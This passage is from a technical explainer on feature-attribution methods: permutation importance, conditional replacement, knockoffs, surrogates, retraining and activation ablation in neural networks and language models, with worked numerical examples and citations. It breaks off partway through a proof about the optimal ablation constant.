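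Captum can return one score for the batch or one for each example. By default it shuffles only once, so an example's score depends on the one random value it receives. In the four-row example, the row with x1 = 2 receives a 3 in the cyclic shift, and its output rises by 2. When neighbours swap values, it receives a 1 and its output falls by 2. Captum subtracts the new output from the original, so the row's score is −2 after the shift and +2 after the swap.

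Averaged over many shuffles, this row's score converges to 2 · (2 − 2.5) = −1. The average for any row is twice the difference between x1 and its mean, so an example with a value near the mean scores about zero, even though the function depends strongly on the feature. Squaring the changes before averaging prevents positive and negative changes from cancelling. If labels are available, an analyst can use the loss instead, as in the local version of permutation importance in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026), which compares an example's loss with its expected loss after resampling the feature.

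Captum subtracts the shuffled result from the original, so an important feature gets a positive score if the result measures accuracy and a negative score if it measures error.

### Shuffling groups together

By default, Captum treats every number in the input as a separate feature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, and changing one rarely has a visible effect on the output. Users can instead supply a mask that assigns numbers to groups. The numbers in a group are then replaced with values from the same partner example and receive the same score. Dividing the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, with all three colour channels in one group, leaves 196 features.

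Each square then receives the contents of the same square in another photograph. Unlike uniform noise, these contents have natural colours and textures, but they may not match their surroundings and can create sharp edges. They can also introduce evidence for another class, such as a cat's face in a picture of a dog. The fall in the probability of "dog" then reflects both the lost content and the added cat's face.

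When several numbers represent one thing, they must be shuffled together. For example, a language model converts each word, or part of a word, into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Shuffling the whole vector inserts the word from the same position in another text, whereas shuffling its numbers separately would produce vectors that correspond to no word. A table may also represent blood type with one column per type, containing a 1 for the patient's type and 0 elsewhere. If an analyst shuffles these columns separately, some patients end up with two blood types and others with none.

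A group's score is generally not the sum of its members' scores. In a linear model, shuffling x1 and x2 together is the same as shuffling the sum β₁x1 + β₂x2. Suppose both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If both coefficients are 1, each feature alone scores 2 per example, but the pair scores 7.6. If the coefficients are 1 and −1, each feature still scores 2, but the pair scores 0.4 because the two effects mostly cancel in real data. Hooker and Mentch point out that single-feature scores are not enough to recover such joint effects.

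PermutationImportance, a software package for this method, offers another way to deal with overlapping features. It shuffles each feature separately to find the most important one. It then leaves that feature shuffled and tests the others again, adding one feature at a time. If two features carry the same information, the second may become much more important once the first is shuffled. For 20 features, a complete ranking takes up to 210 tests instead of 20.

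Shuffling a time series requires choosing whether to shuffle single values, whole time steps or a feature's entire history. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested Captum's method and several others on recurrent, convolutional and Transformer networks. Their synthetic inputs had 50 features at 50 time steps. They distinguished two classes by raising or lowering the values in part of this grid, so they knew which values were informative.

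Most combinations of network and attribution method failed to identify the informative values reliably, even though the networks classified more than 95% of examples correctly. They found the right time steps more often than the right features at those steps. The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did. Methods that change a single value had difficulty partly because many values in the grid carried the same signal, so a network could still classify the example from the rest.

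Ismail and colleagues obtained much better results with a two-step procedure. They masked each time step and measured the total change in the attributions. Where the change exceeded a threshold, they did the same with each feature, then multiplied the two scores. The procedure can be used with any attribution method, including shuffling.

### Training data, held-out data and uncertainty

Breiman's out-of-bag examples were new to the trees that classified them. With a neural network, the analyst has to choose whether to shuffle a feature in the training data or in held-out data. If a network has memorised some diagnoses by patient number, shuffling the numbers raises the loss sharply on the training data but hardly changes it on held-out data, where the numbers were already useless. The training score therefore reflects how much the network uses a feature to fit its training examples, while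 the held-out score reflects how much the feature helps it with new ones. A large gap between the two scores is a sign of overfitting.

Repeated shuffles reduce only part of the uncertainty. An example in the current version of scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* uses 30 shuffles per feature on held-out data from diabetes patients. Shuffling body mass index lowers the model's score by 0.176 on average, from a reference score of 0.356, with a standard deviation of 0.048 between shuffles. The standard error of the average is 0.048/√30, or 0.009. With five shuffles, the default in Debian's copy of scikit-learn's code, *_permutation_importance.py*, it would be 0.021. Neither standard error includes the uncertainty from testing only these patients.

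Merrick's *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* separates the two kinds of uncertainty. For the score on a fixed dataset, it averages the change in loss within each repeat and calculates a confidence interval from the variation between repeats. For the score in the wider population, it uses the variation between individual changes in loss. With N examples and K repeats, the formula for the population interval treats all N · K changes as independent, which makes the interval too narrow if K is large. A hundred repeats on 100 patients provide less information about the population than 10,000 patients do. A simple remedy is to average each patient's changes first and then calculate the standard error from the N averages.

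*A Central Limit Theorem for the permutation importance measure* (2024) gives conditions under which a random forest's permutation importance score approximately follows a normal distribution, but the results do not carry over directly to deep networks. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) offers several methods of statistical inference and displays a warning if the user repeats the analysis on fewer than 10 random resamples of the data.

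*One Permutation Is All You Need* (Dorador, 2025) replaces repeated random shuffles with one deterministic permutation, which is faster and gives the same score every time. But that score can differ from the average over all shuffles. In the four-row example, a cyclic shift always gives 12, while the average is 10. With thousands of examples, the difference is usually small.

### The case for shuffling and its main assumption

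The strongest argument for shuffling is that the analyst doesn't need to choose a range or a neutral value, because every replacement is a value that occurs in the data. Shuffling also preserves how often each value occurs, so an outlier, such as the income of 10 million in the earlier example, goes to at most one person at a time. The result is the same whether the network receives incomes or their logarithms, as long as the network makes the same predictions, because shuffling only reorders the values.

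The method works on any trained model without retraining, whereas removing 20 features one at a time would mean training 20 new networks. Hooker and Mentch argue against the method but acknowledge that it takes little computation, is statistically stable and easy to explain, and has no settings to tune.

Shuffling keeps each feature's marginal distribution but breaks its links to the other features. Its main assumption is that the network's output is still meaningful for the resulting combinations of values. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) states this as a formal condition for estimating permutation importance, requiring that the shuffled inputs stay within the region that the real data cover.

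Features in real data are often linked, so shuffling one can produce unrealistic examples, such as the retired children described in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026). Critics object that a score from such inputs partly measures how the network extrapolates. Defenders reply that breaking the links is the right way to find out what causes the network's output to change. The same issue arises when researchers shuffle activations inside a network instead of its inputs.

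Shuffling related features as a group can prevent some impossible combinations. If the analyst shuffles age and employment status together, no child will be listed as retired, but the pair gets only one score. The pair may still conflict with a third feature, such as the year in which the person left school. Adding every related feature to the group would remove these conflicts, but in a dataset where most features are related, the group would contain nearly all of them.

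## Drawing replacements that fit the other features

Conditional replacement draws new values that are plausible given the rest of the example, so it can avoid impossible combinations without grouping related features. Much of the case for it comes from Hooker and Mentch, joined by Siyu Zhou in a later version of their paper. They argue that shuffling a feature that depends on others moves many examples into regions where the network had little or no training data, so the score partly measures how the network extrapolates.

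For example, if two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, their difference, x1 − x2, has a variance of 2 · (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. Shuffling x1 makes the features independent and raises this variance to 2.

| Values of x1 | Gap larger than 1 | Gap larger than 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5% | 0.0008% |
| Shuffled | 48% | 16% |
| Uniform between −3 and 3 | 67% | 36% |
| Conditional draw | 2.5% | 0.0008% |

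A dataset of 10,000 examples will probably contain no gap larger than 2, but a single shuffle creates about 1,600 of them.

Training does little to determine a network's output for inputs far from the training data. Suppose one network computes f = x1 and another computes g = x1 + max(0, |x1 − x2| − 1). They agree exactly on 97.5% of real examples and have a mean squared difference of 0.001, so a test set would hardly distinguish them. But shuffling x2 gives an average squared change in output of 0 for f and 0.56 for g. Drawing x2 conditionally on x1 instead gives 0 for f and about 0.002 for g. Networks trained on the same data can differ in this way by chance. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on correlated data, predictions varied much more between networks in regions far from the data.

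Covert and colleagues add an argument from probability theory. Suppose two medical tests always agree, and half of all patients test positive. A network puts the probability of disease at 0.9 if both results are positive and 0.1 if both are negative. If we know only that the first result is positive, the probability is 0.9, because the second must be positive too. Shuffling the second result makes it negative for half of these patients, so the average includes the network's output for contradictory results, which never occur in the data. If that output is 0.5, the average is 0.7, and if it is 0.05, the average is 0.475.

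They prove that averaging over conditional draws is the only feature-removal method consistent with both the laws of probability and the data distribution. Uniform draws also give valid probabilities, but for an imaginary population in which all features are independent and uniformly distributed.

### Shuffling among similar examples

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, illustrate the problem with hospitals. Those with more surgical complications also have higher death rates, but the correlation disappears when researchers compare only patients who were similarly ill. Shuffling the complication rate breaks its link to severity of illness as well as its link to mortality, and either break can produce a positive score. They therefore shuffle a feature only among examples with similar values of the other features. For a random forest,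 the procedure has four steps:

1. Record each tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag examples.
2. Collect the cutpoints at which the tree splits the other features, and extend each one across the whole feature space to form a grid.
3. Shuffle feature j within each cell of the grid and record the accuracy again.
4. Average the fall in accuracy over all trees.

If a cell contains people between 1.90 and 2.00 metres tall, someone who is 1.95 metres tall can only receive the weight of another person in that range.

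The result depends on how fine the grid is. For the two normal features, a single cutpoint at x2 = 0 reduces the share of gaps larger than 1 from 48% to about 27%, still far above the 2.5% in the real data. More cutpoints bring the share closer to that of the real data but leave fewer examples in each cell. Ten features with one cutpoint each form 1,024 cells, and an example alone in its cell keeps its own value. To limit this problem, Strobl and colleagues used only features whose correlation with feature j was at least 0.2.

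One test of the method used simulated data with 12 features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of these four. Conditional shuffling gave the two strongest of them about the same scores as two independent features with equally large coefficients. It still overstated the importance of the other two, which had small or zero coefficients, but much less than ordinary shuffling did. In a dataset of 310 amino acid sequences, conditional shuffling moved one property from 11th to 7th place, ahead of two others that were correlated with influential features.

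The equal scores in the simulation suggest that the grid was fairly coarse. Given the other three features in its group, each correlated feature has only 13% of its variance left. Exact conditional draws would therefore give it a much lower score than an independent feature with the same coefficient, at least in a linear model. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010), Nicodemus, Strobl and colleagues used larger trees, which have more cutpoints, and found that independent features scored higher than correlated ones in some settings. They note that neither this pattern nor the opposite one from ordinary shuffling matches the model that generated the data.

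Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, let users adjust the threshold for choosing related features. This threshold determines whether the scores are closer to those from ordinary shuffling or strict conditioning. There may be no single correct setting. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* (2014) describes high scores for features that are merely correlated with influential ones as "not outright wrong", because there are several concepts of importance.

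### Shuffling residuals

A deep network has no cutpoints from which to build a grid. Fisher and colleagues proposed a version of model reliance that uses regression instead:

1. Train a second model to predict feature j from the other features.
2. Subtract its prediction from each example's actual value to get the residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals across examples.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for the example that receives it.
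5. Run the network on the new values and measure the rise in loss.

In the linear example, the best prediction of x1 is 0.9 · x2. If x1 and x2 are both 2, the prediction is 1.8 and the residual is 0.2. Replacing that residual with −0.5 changes x1 to 1.3, whereas an ordinary shuffle could have changed it to −2.

The method assumes that any residual could have occurred in any example. This is true of normally distributed features, but often false of others. If a student with a predicted income of 20,000 is given a residual of −60,000 from a richer person, the student's new income is −40,000. When a feature can only be 0 or 1, the new value is usually some other number. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* shows the same problem for two strongly correlated features that are uniform between 0 and 1, where some of the new points fall outside that range.

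The paper, by Borgonovo, Cappelli, Lu, Plischke and Rudin, fixes this by transforming the data first. They replace each value with the value at the same rank in a standard normal distribution, so the median becomes 0 and the 99th percentile becomes 2.33. They then shuffle residuals on this scale and convert the results back. Suppose x2 is 0.99 and the correlation is 0.95. On the original scale, the prediction for x1 is about 0.98, and adding a typical residual of 0.1 gives an impossible 1.08. On the normal scale, the prediction is 0.95 · 2.33 = 2.21, and adding a typical residual of 0.31 gives 2.52, which converts back to 0.994.

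The new values provably have the same joint distribution as the originals if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution once each is separately transformed to a normal distribution. Even if this assumption is false, the transformation keeps every new value within its feature's range, but the combinations of values may be wrong.

For example, engineers often give a network the time of day as a sine and a cosine, so that 23:59 is close to 00:00. Each pair is a point on a circle, so if the cosine is 0, the sine is 1 or −1, and if the cosine is 1, the sine is 0. When times are spread evenly over the day, the average sine is 0 for every cosine, so a regression of the sine on the cosine always predicts 0 and the residual is the sine itself. Shuffling residuals is then the same as ordinary shuffling, with or without the transformation,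 and may pair midnight's cosine of 1 with a sine other than 0, which matches no time of day.

Cynthia Rudin co-authored both the paper by Fisher and colleagues that defines model reliance through shuffling and the 2026 paper that calls unrestricted permutation flawed. The later paper builds on the earlier one, which had already suggested shuffling residuals.

The 2026 paper also tests an approach that needs no second model. It divides a feature's range into intervals and moves each example's value only to the two ends of its own interval, so no value changes by more than the interval's width. But the score depends on the intervals chosen. For f = x1 and intervals of width w, the score is w²/2, so halving the width divides the score by four. A variant that divides by the width measures the function's average squared slope instead, and gives correlated and independent features the same score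 if their slopes and variances are equal.

### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 to limit the share of irrelevant features among those a researcher selects. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, generated without using the labels. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. Replacing one feature with its knockoff therefore produces an input that has the same distribution as the original data.

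An exact duplicate of a feature satisfies this definition, but replacing a feature with its duplicate changes nothing. Researchers therefore make knockoffs as different from the originals as the definition allows. When two normal features have a correlation of 0.9 and each is equally correlated with its own knockoff, that second correlation can't be lower than 0.8. For f = x1, the average squared change in output is then 2 · (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, close to the 0.38 from a conditional draw.

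Exact knockoffs require the joint distribution of all the features, which researchers rarely know. Borgonovo and colleagues generate knockoffs after the same transformation to a normal scale, and prove them valid under the same copula assumption. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion warn in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) that even a fairly small mismatch between the knockoffs and the real distribution can cause large errors.

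### False positives in deep networks

Chamma and colleagues want to know whether a feature carries information about the label that the other features lack. This matters, for example, when a hospital has to decide whether an additional measurement is worth its cost. The researchers show that ordinary shuffling can give a positive score to a feature that carries no such information, even with unlimited test data.

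Suppose the label is x2 plus noise, so x1 adds no information about the label once x2 is known. A network trained on limited data learns 0.1 · x1 + 0.9 · x2 instead of x2. Its error, apart from the noise, is 0.1 · (x2 − x1), which has a mean square of 0.01 · 0.2 = 0.002. Shuffling x1 raises the mean square to 0.01 · 2 = 0.02, so the score of x1 is 0.018, which will be statistically significant on a large enough test set. Drawing x1 conditionally on x2 instead leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the expected loss stays the same and the score is 0, even though the network uses x1.

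Their method trains a deep network to predict the label and a random forest to predict each feature from the others. They shuffle the forest's residuals many times and average the rise in loss. Dividing this average by an estimate of its standard deviation gives a test statistic, which they convert to a p-value. They prove that, under certain conditions on the network, the false positive rate approaches the chosen level as the training and test sets grow.

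In simulations with 300 examples and 100 features in ten correlated groups, only five features influenced the outcome. As the correlations within groups rose from 0 to 0.8, ordinary shuffling, applied to the same kind of network, had a false-positive rate above the intended 5%, but the conditional method did not. The two methods ranked the features almost equally well, so the conditional method's advantage was in deciding which scores differ from zero.

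In a larger comparison of nine methods, five reliably controlled false positives. Two of those five, knockoffs and retraining without the feature, often missed relevant features, while the conditional method with a deep network detected them well. So did the random-forest method of Strobl and colleagues, but it did not control false positives consistently.

Chamma and colleagues also predicted volunteers' ages from brain scans and social variables, using data on 8,357 people from the UK Biobank. Ordinary shuffling identified 66 brain measurements as important, and the conditional method rejected 16 of them. This fits the theory, but nobody knows which of the 16 are truly irrelevant.

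### Generators and surrogates

A method that removes one feature at a time needs one conditional model per feature. Shapley values need a conditional distribution for every subset of features, and there are too many subsets to fit a separate model for each. Analysts could instead look for real examples that match on the features they keep, but they will find hardly any when there are many features or the values are continuous.

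A generative model can learn all of these distributions at once. Given the known part of an input, such as the visible part of a photograph, it produces a plausible version of the rest. The analyst then runs the original network on the completed input. Covert and colleagues cite work from 2019 that built such a generator into several existing attribution methods and improved their results on numerous metrics.

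A surrogate model skips the replacement values and directly learns what the network would output on average. To train it, the analyst repeats three steps:

1. Pick a real example and record the original network's output.
2. Choose a random subset of features and hide them with a placeholder that never occurs in the data.
3. Adjust the surrogate so that its output for the incomplete example is closer to the recorded output.

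Suppose the original network outputs x1, and the surrogate receives only x2 = 2. During training, this incomplete input is paired with many different target outputs, which average 1.8. Predicting the average minimizes the squared error, so the surrogate learns 1.8, the mean over conditional draws. Covert and colleagues prove that the surrogate learns this mean with either squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The choice of hidden features must not depend on the example, because it could then reveal information about the hidden values.

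Once trained, a surrogate needs only one run per subset, whereas a generator needs a run for every draw. But the surrogate gives only the average output, not the replacement values that led to it, so an analyst can't check those values for implausible combinations.

### A comparison of removal strategies

Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations of removal strategy, measured behaviour and summary on three datasets. The first was census data with 12 features, which an ensemble of decision trees used to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. With so few features, they could train a separate model for each of the 4,096 subsets and use the attributions from these models as a reference. Across 256 people, attributions from the surrogate were the closest to this reference on average, although a few had large errors. Those from fixed values and uniform draws tended to be furthest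 from it. Marginal draws were sometimes competitive with the surrogate, perhaps because the features in this dataset depend only weakly on each other.

The second test used a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. The test measured how much the loss rose as pixels were removed from 100 images, starting with the highest-ranked. This was done in three ways: setting pixels to zero, using the surrogate, and using another network that had learned to handle missing pixels. The table gives the results for Shapley values, with higher numbers indicating a better ranking.

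| Replacement in the attribution | Test with zeros | Test with surrogate | Test with other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10.3 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Uniform | 5.0 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Marginal | 6.8 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Surrogate | 4.4 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

In both the test with zeros and the test with the surrogate, the attributions that ranked the pixels best were those that removed pixels in the same way as the test. A test can therefore favour attributions that share its method of removal. The third test favours attributions that used the surrogate because it also approximates conditional replacement, even though no attribution used that test's network. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the test measures the information in the pixels more than faithfulness to the original network.

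For the third dataset, they ranked 100 genes by how much each helped a logistic regression classify breast tumours, then trained new models on the top 1 to 20 genes. The surrogate with Shapley values selected the most useful genes overall, and uniform draws consistently did poorly. This is good evidence for using conditional replacement to choose features for a new model, but weaker evidence for using it to explain an existing one.

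### Errors in the second model

Conditional replacement depends on the accuracy of the model that supplies the new values. Suppose the regression in the linear example learns to predict 0.5 · x2 instead of 0.9 · x2. The residuals then still depend on x2, and shuffling them removes that dependence. As a result, the two features differ by more than 1 in about 20% of the new examples, compared with 2.5% for correct conditional draws and 48% for ordinary shuffling.

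Overfitting, by contrast, makes every score too low. If a flexible model memorises the values of x1, the residuals are close to zero and the replacements hardly differ from the originals. Chamma and colleagues found that tuning the depth of the forest's trees was important for reliable p-values, and warned that the forest may become inaccurate with too many features.

Analysts can check for some of these errors by comparing plots of real and replaced data, or by training a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier succeeds, the replacements don't fit the other features. They may still be wrong if it fails, because it can miss errors.

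### Retraining without the feature

Retraining avoids artificial inputs. The analyst deletes the feature, trains a new network and compares its loss with the original's. The analyst can instead shuffle the feature in the training data, so that the new network learns to ignore it. Shuffling keeps the number of inputs the same, so the two networks are equally complex and their losses are easier to compare.

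Both options measure how well a new network could predict without the feature, which may have little to do with how the existing network works. For f = x1, a network trained without x1 learns to predict 0.9 · x2, and its mean squared error is only 0.19 higher. The increase is small because x2 is useful for predicting x1, even though the original network ignores x2. The conditional score is twice as large, at 0.38, because a conditional draw loses the same information and also adds the randomness of the new value.

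Hooker and Mentch compared ordinary shuffling with retraining, using random forests on a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features. Many features ranked similarly under both methods, but temperature ranked high under shuffling and low after retraining. This is probably because the data also include the season and a "feels-like" temperature, so a new forest could use those instead of the original measurement. Someone choosing features by their shuffling scores might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which would probably have been a mistake.

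Retraining also takes much longer, because every feature or subset of features requires a new network. Networks trained on the same data with different random starting weights differ slightly in accuracy, which can hide the effect of a minor feature unless the analyst trains several networks for each set of features.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, take the strictest position on artificial inputs. They consider an attribution valid only if it comes from the unmodified dataset. This requirement rules out ordinary shuffling and the usual estimates of Shapley values. Retraining on every subset of features meets it, but they note that this is computationally infeasible.

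Their own method estimates how common the example's feature value is among examples that the network assigns to the same class, and subtracts how common it is among all the others. It is fast because it does not run the network on any new inputs, but it measures an association between feature values and predictions. Suppose a network classifies examples by whether x1 is positive and ignores x2. If high values of x2 are more common in the positive class, they still get a positive score.

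### Features with close substitutes

Conditional replacement and retraining both give low scores to features that others can nearly replace. For f = x1, the scores depend on the correlation between x1 and x2 as follows:

| Correlation | Shuffling | Conditional draw | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

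At a correlation of 1, x1 scores zero even though it alone determines the output. Chamma and colleagues think this follows from the definition of conditional importance, so no estimation method can avoid it. They suggest removing such duplicates before the analysis. Images have the same problem because neighbouring pixels are so similar. When Covert and colleagues used the surrogate to remove single pixels from the handwritten digits, the effect was negligible and the attributions were mostly noise.

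One remedy is to replace close substitutes as a group, conditional on the remaining features. Shapley values give each feature its own score and avoid the zeros, because they also include what a feature adds when its substitutes are hidden. But with conditional replacement, perfectly correlated features always get equal Shapley values, even if the network uses only one of them.

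## Replacing activations inside the network

All the replacements so far change a network's input. Researchers also replace activations inside the network to find out which parts contribute to its output, a method they call ablation. The ablated part may be a single unit, a channel (the grid of numbers that one filter of an image classifier produces) or an attention head (a component of a language model that moves information between the words of a text).

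Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, treat a network as an ordered list of components, each of which receives only the outputs of earlier ones. Replacing the value of a component A on an example x takes four steps:

1. Run the network on x and record its output.
2. Run it again, but stop after computing A.
3. Overwrite the value of A with a replacement value a.
4. Compute the later components as usual and compare the new output with the recorded one.

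The analyst can also change A's value for only one of the later components that receive it. This gives more detail but takes many more tests. GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model that many of these studies use, has 144 attention heads and 12 blocks of ordinary neurons, but 32,491 connections between components.

Sometimes the object of interest is a direction instead of a unit. A layer's activations form a vector h. If v is a vector of length 1, the amount of h in the direction of v is the dot product v · h. Replacing this amount with a number c gives

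h′ = h − (v · h)v + cv,

which leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. If v has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, the formula replaces a single unit.

Most current language models are transformers, in which every head and block adds its output to a running total. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that zeroing a component's output is therefore equivalent to deleting the component, and that inserting its mean is equivalent to replacing the component with a constant. Zero thus means that nothing is added, whereas in an image it may just mean black. But the later layers were trained with the component present, so removing it may disrupt them even if it carried no information about the example.

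### Input counterparts

Most of these methods have a counterpart among the replacements for input features.

| Method | Replacement for the activation | Input counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Fixed value |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a dataset | Fixed value |
| Gaussian noise | The original plus normally distributed noise | Random perturbation |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another, randomly chosen input | Shuffling |
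| Matched-input ablation | Its value on a similar input that lacks the relevant information | Conditional replacement |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that changes the output least | A fitted fixed value |

Matched inputs only loosely resemble conditional replacement. Li and Janson note that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. A replacement value drawn conditional on all of them would be nearly the same as the original, so every neuron would score about zero, like the input feature with a perfect substitute in the previous section. Researchers therefore choose what to hold fixed. To test whether a model keeps track of names, for example, they might change the names in a sentence and keep the other words.

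Uniform replacement is a poor fit for activations because most of them, unlike pixel brightness, have no natural range. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a layer of the language model LLaMA2-7B in which the largest activation had a magnitude of 2,622, the hundredth largest 10.6 and the median 0.2. More than 99% of values drawn uniformly between −2,622 and 2,622 would have a magnitude above 10.6.

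Giving each unit its own range solves only part of the problem. In LLaMA2-7B, the huge values occur in two positions of the activation vector, and only for a few words or punctuation marks in a text, such as the first word. A uniform draw from the full range of either position would nearly always fall between the huge values and the ordinary ones, where real activations are rare.

Drawing replacement activations from a fixed range such as 0 to 1 is no better. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activations ten times as large without changing the network's predictions. Draws between 0 and 1 would then give the unit a different score.

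### Learned masks over channels

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, extended a method for images to activations. The original method searches for the region of a given size that produces the highest score for a class when the rest of the image is blurry. The extension searches for channels instead. They applied it to a layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet with 528 channels, each a grid of 14 by 14 numbers:

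1. Assign each channel a mask value between 0 and 1, and multiply all the numbers in the channel by it.
2. Run the rest of the network on the result and record the score for the correct class.
3. Adjust the mask by gradient descent to raise this score, with a penalty that pushes a chosen number of mask values towards 1 and the others towards 0.
4. Repeat the search for different numbers of channels, and select the smallest number that gives at least the original score.

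For one photograph, 25 channels were enough. A mask value of 0 sets the whole channel to zero, so the method is a form of zero ablation. Because it tests channels in combination, it can find a useful group even if removing any one member would have little effect. Fong and colleagues also averaged the masks over all test images of a class to find the most important channel for that class. Pictures they generated to strongly activate two of these channels looked specific to the class.

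The search selects channels that give a high class score, so it tends to keep evidence for the class and discard evidence against it. Twenty-five channels can therefore reach the original score without reproducing how the full network computed it. Many later studies of language models instead look for components that keep the output close to the original.

### A unit with a constant offset

Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the output includes 2 times this activation. If a new value Z replaces the activation h, the output changes by 2(h − Z). When Z is independent of h and has variance v, the average squared change is

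4 · [0.1² + v + (5 − mean of Z)²].

The square root of this average gives the typical change in output:

| Replacement | Average squared change | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 · (0.01 + 25) = 100.04 | 10.0 |
| Mean | 4 · 0.01 = 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Resample | 4 · (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.08 | 0.28 |

Zeroing the unit has 50 times the effect of inserting its mean, but almost all of that effect comes from the mean of 5, which is the same for every example. Another network could have a unit with a mean of 0 and add the missing 10 to the network's output as a bias. It would make the same predictions, but zeroing its unit would change the output by only 0.2. Zero ablation therefore partly measures whether a network stores a constant in the unit or in a bias.

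The formula does not cover adding noise or swapping activations between matched inputs, because those replacements depend on the original value. Noise with three times the unit's standard deviation changes the output by about 0.6, although the noisy activation still has a correlation of 0.32 with the original. If the unit's activations on matched inputs have a correlation of 0.9, swapping them changes the output by only about 0.09.

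Constants of this kind can be very large in real models. Sun and colleagues found an activation in LLaMA2-7B with a mean of about 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. When they set four such activations to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Accuracy stayed at 69% when they set the four activations to their means instead, and zeroing four median-sized activations also had no effect.

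Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiment with more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). The table combines results from both studies and shows each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Original | Huge activations set to zero | Huge activations set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
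| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Inserting the mean was harmless in all of these models, but the effect of zeroing ranged from negligible to catastrophic. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would badly damage.

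Large constants can also distort the ranking of directions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and describe each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. They ranked the directions by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then trained a second autoencoder on the same GPT-2 activations from a different random start. On average, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked directions had no close match in the second autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 random directions.

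They attribute this to huge activations. Each autoencoder rebuilds these activations from a different group of directions that only roughly point the right way, and their errors cancel out. Zeroing one of these directions breaks the cancellation and damages the model. In GPT-2, the huge activations occur at the start of a text. Leaving the first position out of the ranking raised the share of top directions with a match from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining.

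When activations have means near zero, zero ablation and mean ablation insert nearly the same value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two on tests of grammar and finds that their effects correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models with means near zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where many means are far from zero. Results from GPT-2 may therefore overstate how much the choice between them matters in other models.

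### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can make the output worse. Deletion removes information that the later layers need. Spoofing, as they call it, inserts false information. The later layers then either respond as they would to a different input or receive a contradictory combination of information that never occurred in training.

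Suppose a classifier has two classes and relies on one unit, whose activation is 4.6 for examples of class 1 and −4.6 for examples of class 2. An activation of 4.6 gives class 1 a probability of 99%, one of −4.6 gives it 1%, and one of 0 gives it 50%. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones:

- Replacing the activation with 0 gives a loss of 0.64. The classifier no longer has any information about the class, and its output is suitably undecided.
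- Replacing it with the activation from an example of the other class gives a loss of 4.50, because the output is now confident and wrong.
- If the classes are equally common, resampling inserts the wrong class half the time and gives an average loss of 2.25.

Neither 0 nor a random example's activation contains information about the current example, so the difference between 0.64 and 2.25 is entirely due to false information.

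This distinction does not depend on whether the activations are off-distribution. Since the neurons in a layer nearly determine one another, almost any replacement produces a combination that real inputs would not produce. Li and Janson consider this harmless if the later layers respond to the new value as they did to the old one. A realistic combination can still contain false information, as in the example, where 4.6 and −4.6 are both normal activations but swapping them leads to the wrong answer.

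### The optimal constant

To keep the effect of false information as small as possible, Li and Janson replace a component with the constant that changes the model's output least. Let M(x) be the original output and M(x, a) the output when a replaces the component's activation. The expected loss for a constant a is

g(a) = average over examples x of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where L measures the difference between the two outputs. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that minimises g(a). They call the resulting loss the ablation loss gap.

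No replacement that is independent of the example can have a lower expected loss. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the replacement is a random value A, drawn without regard to the example.
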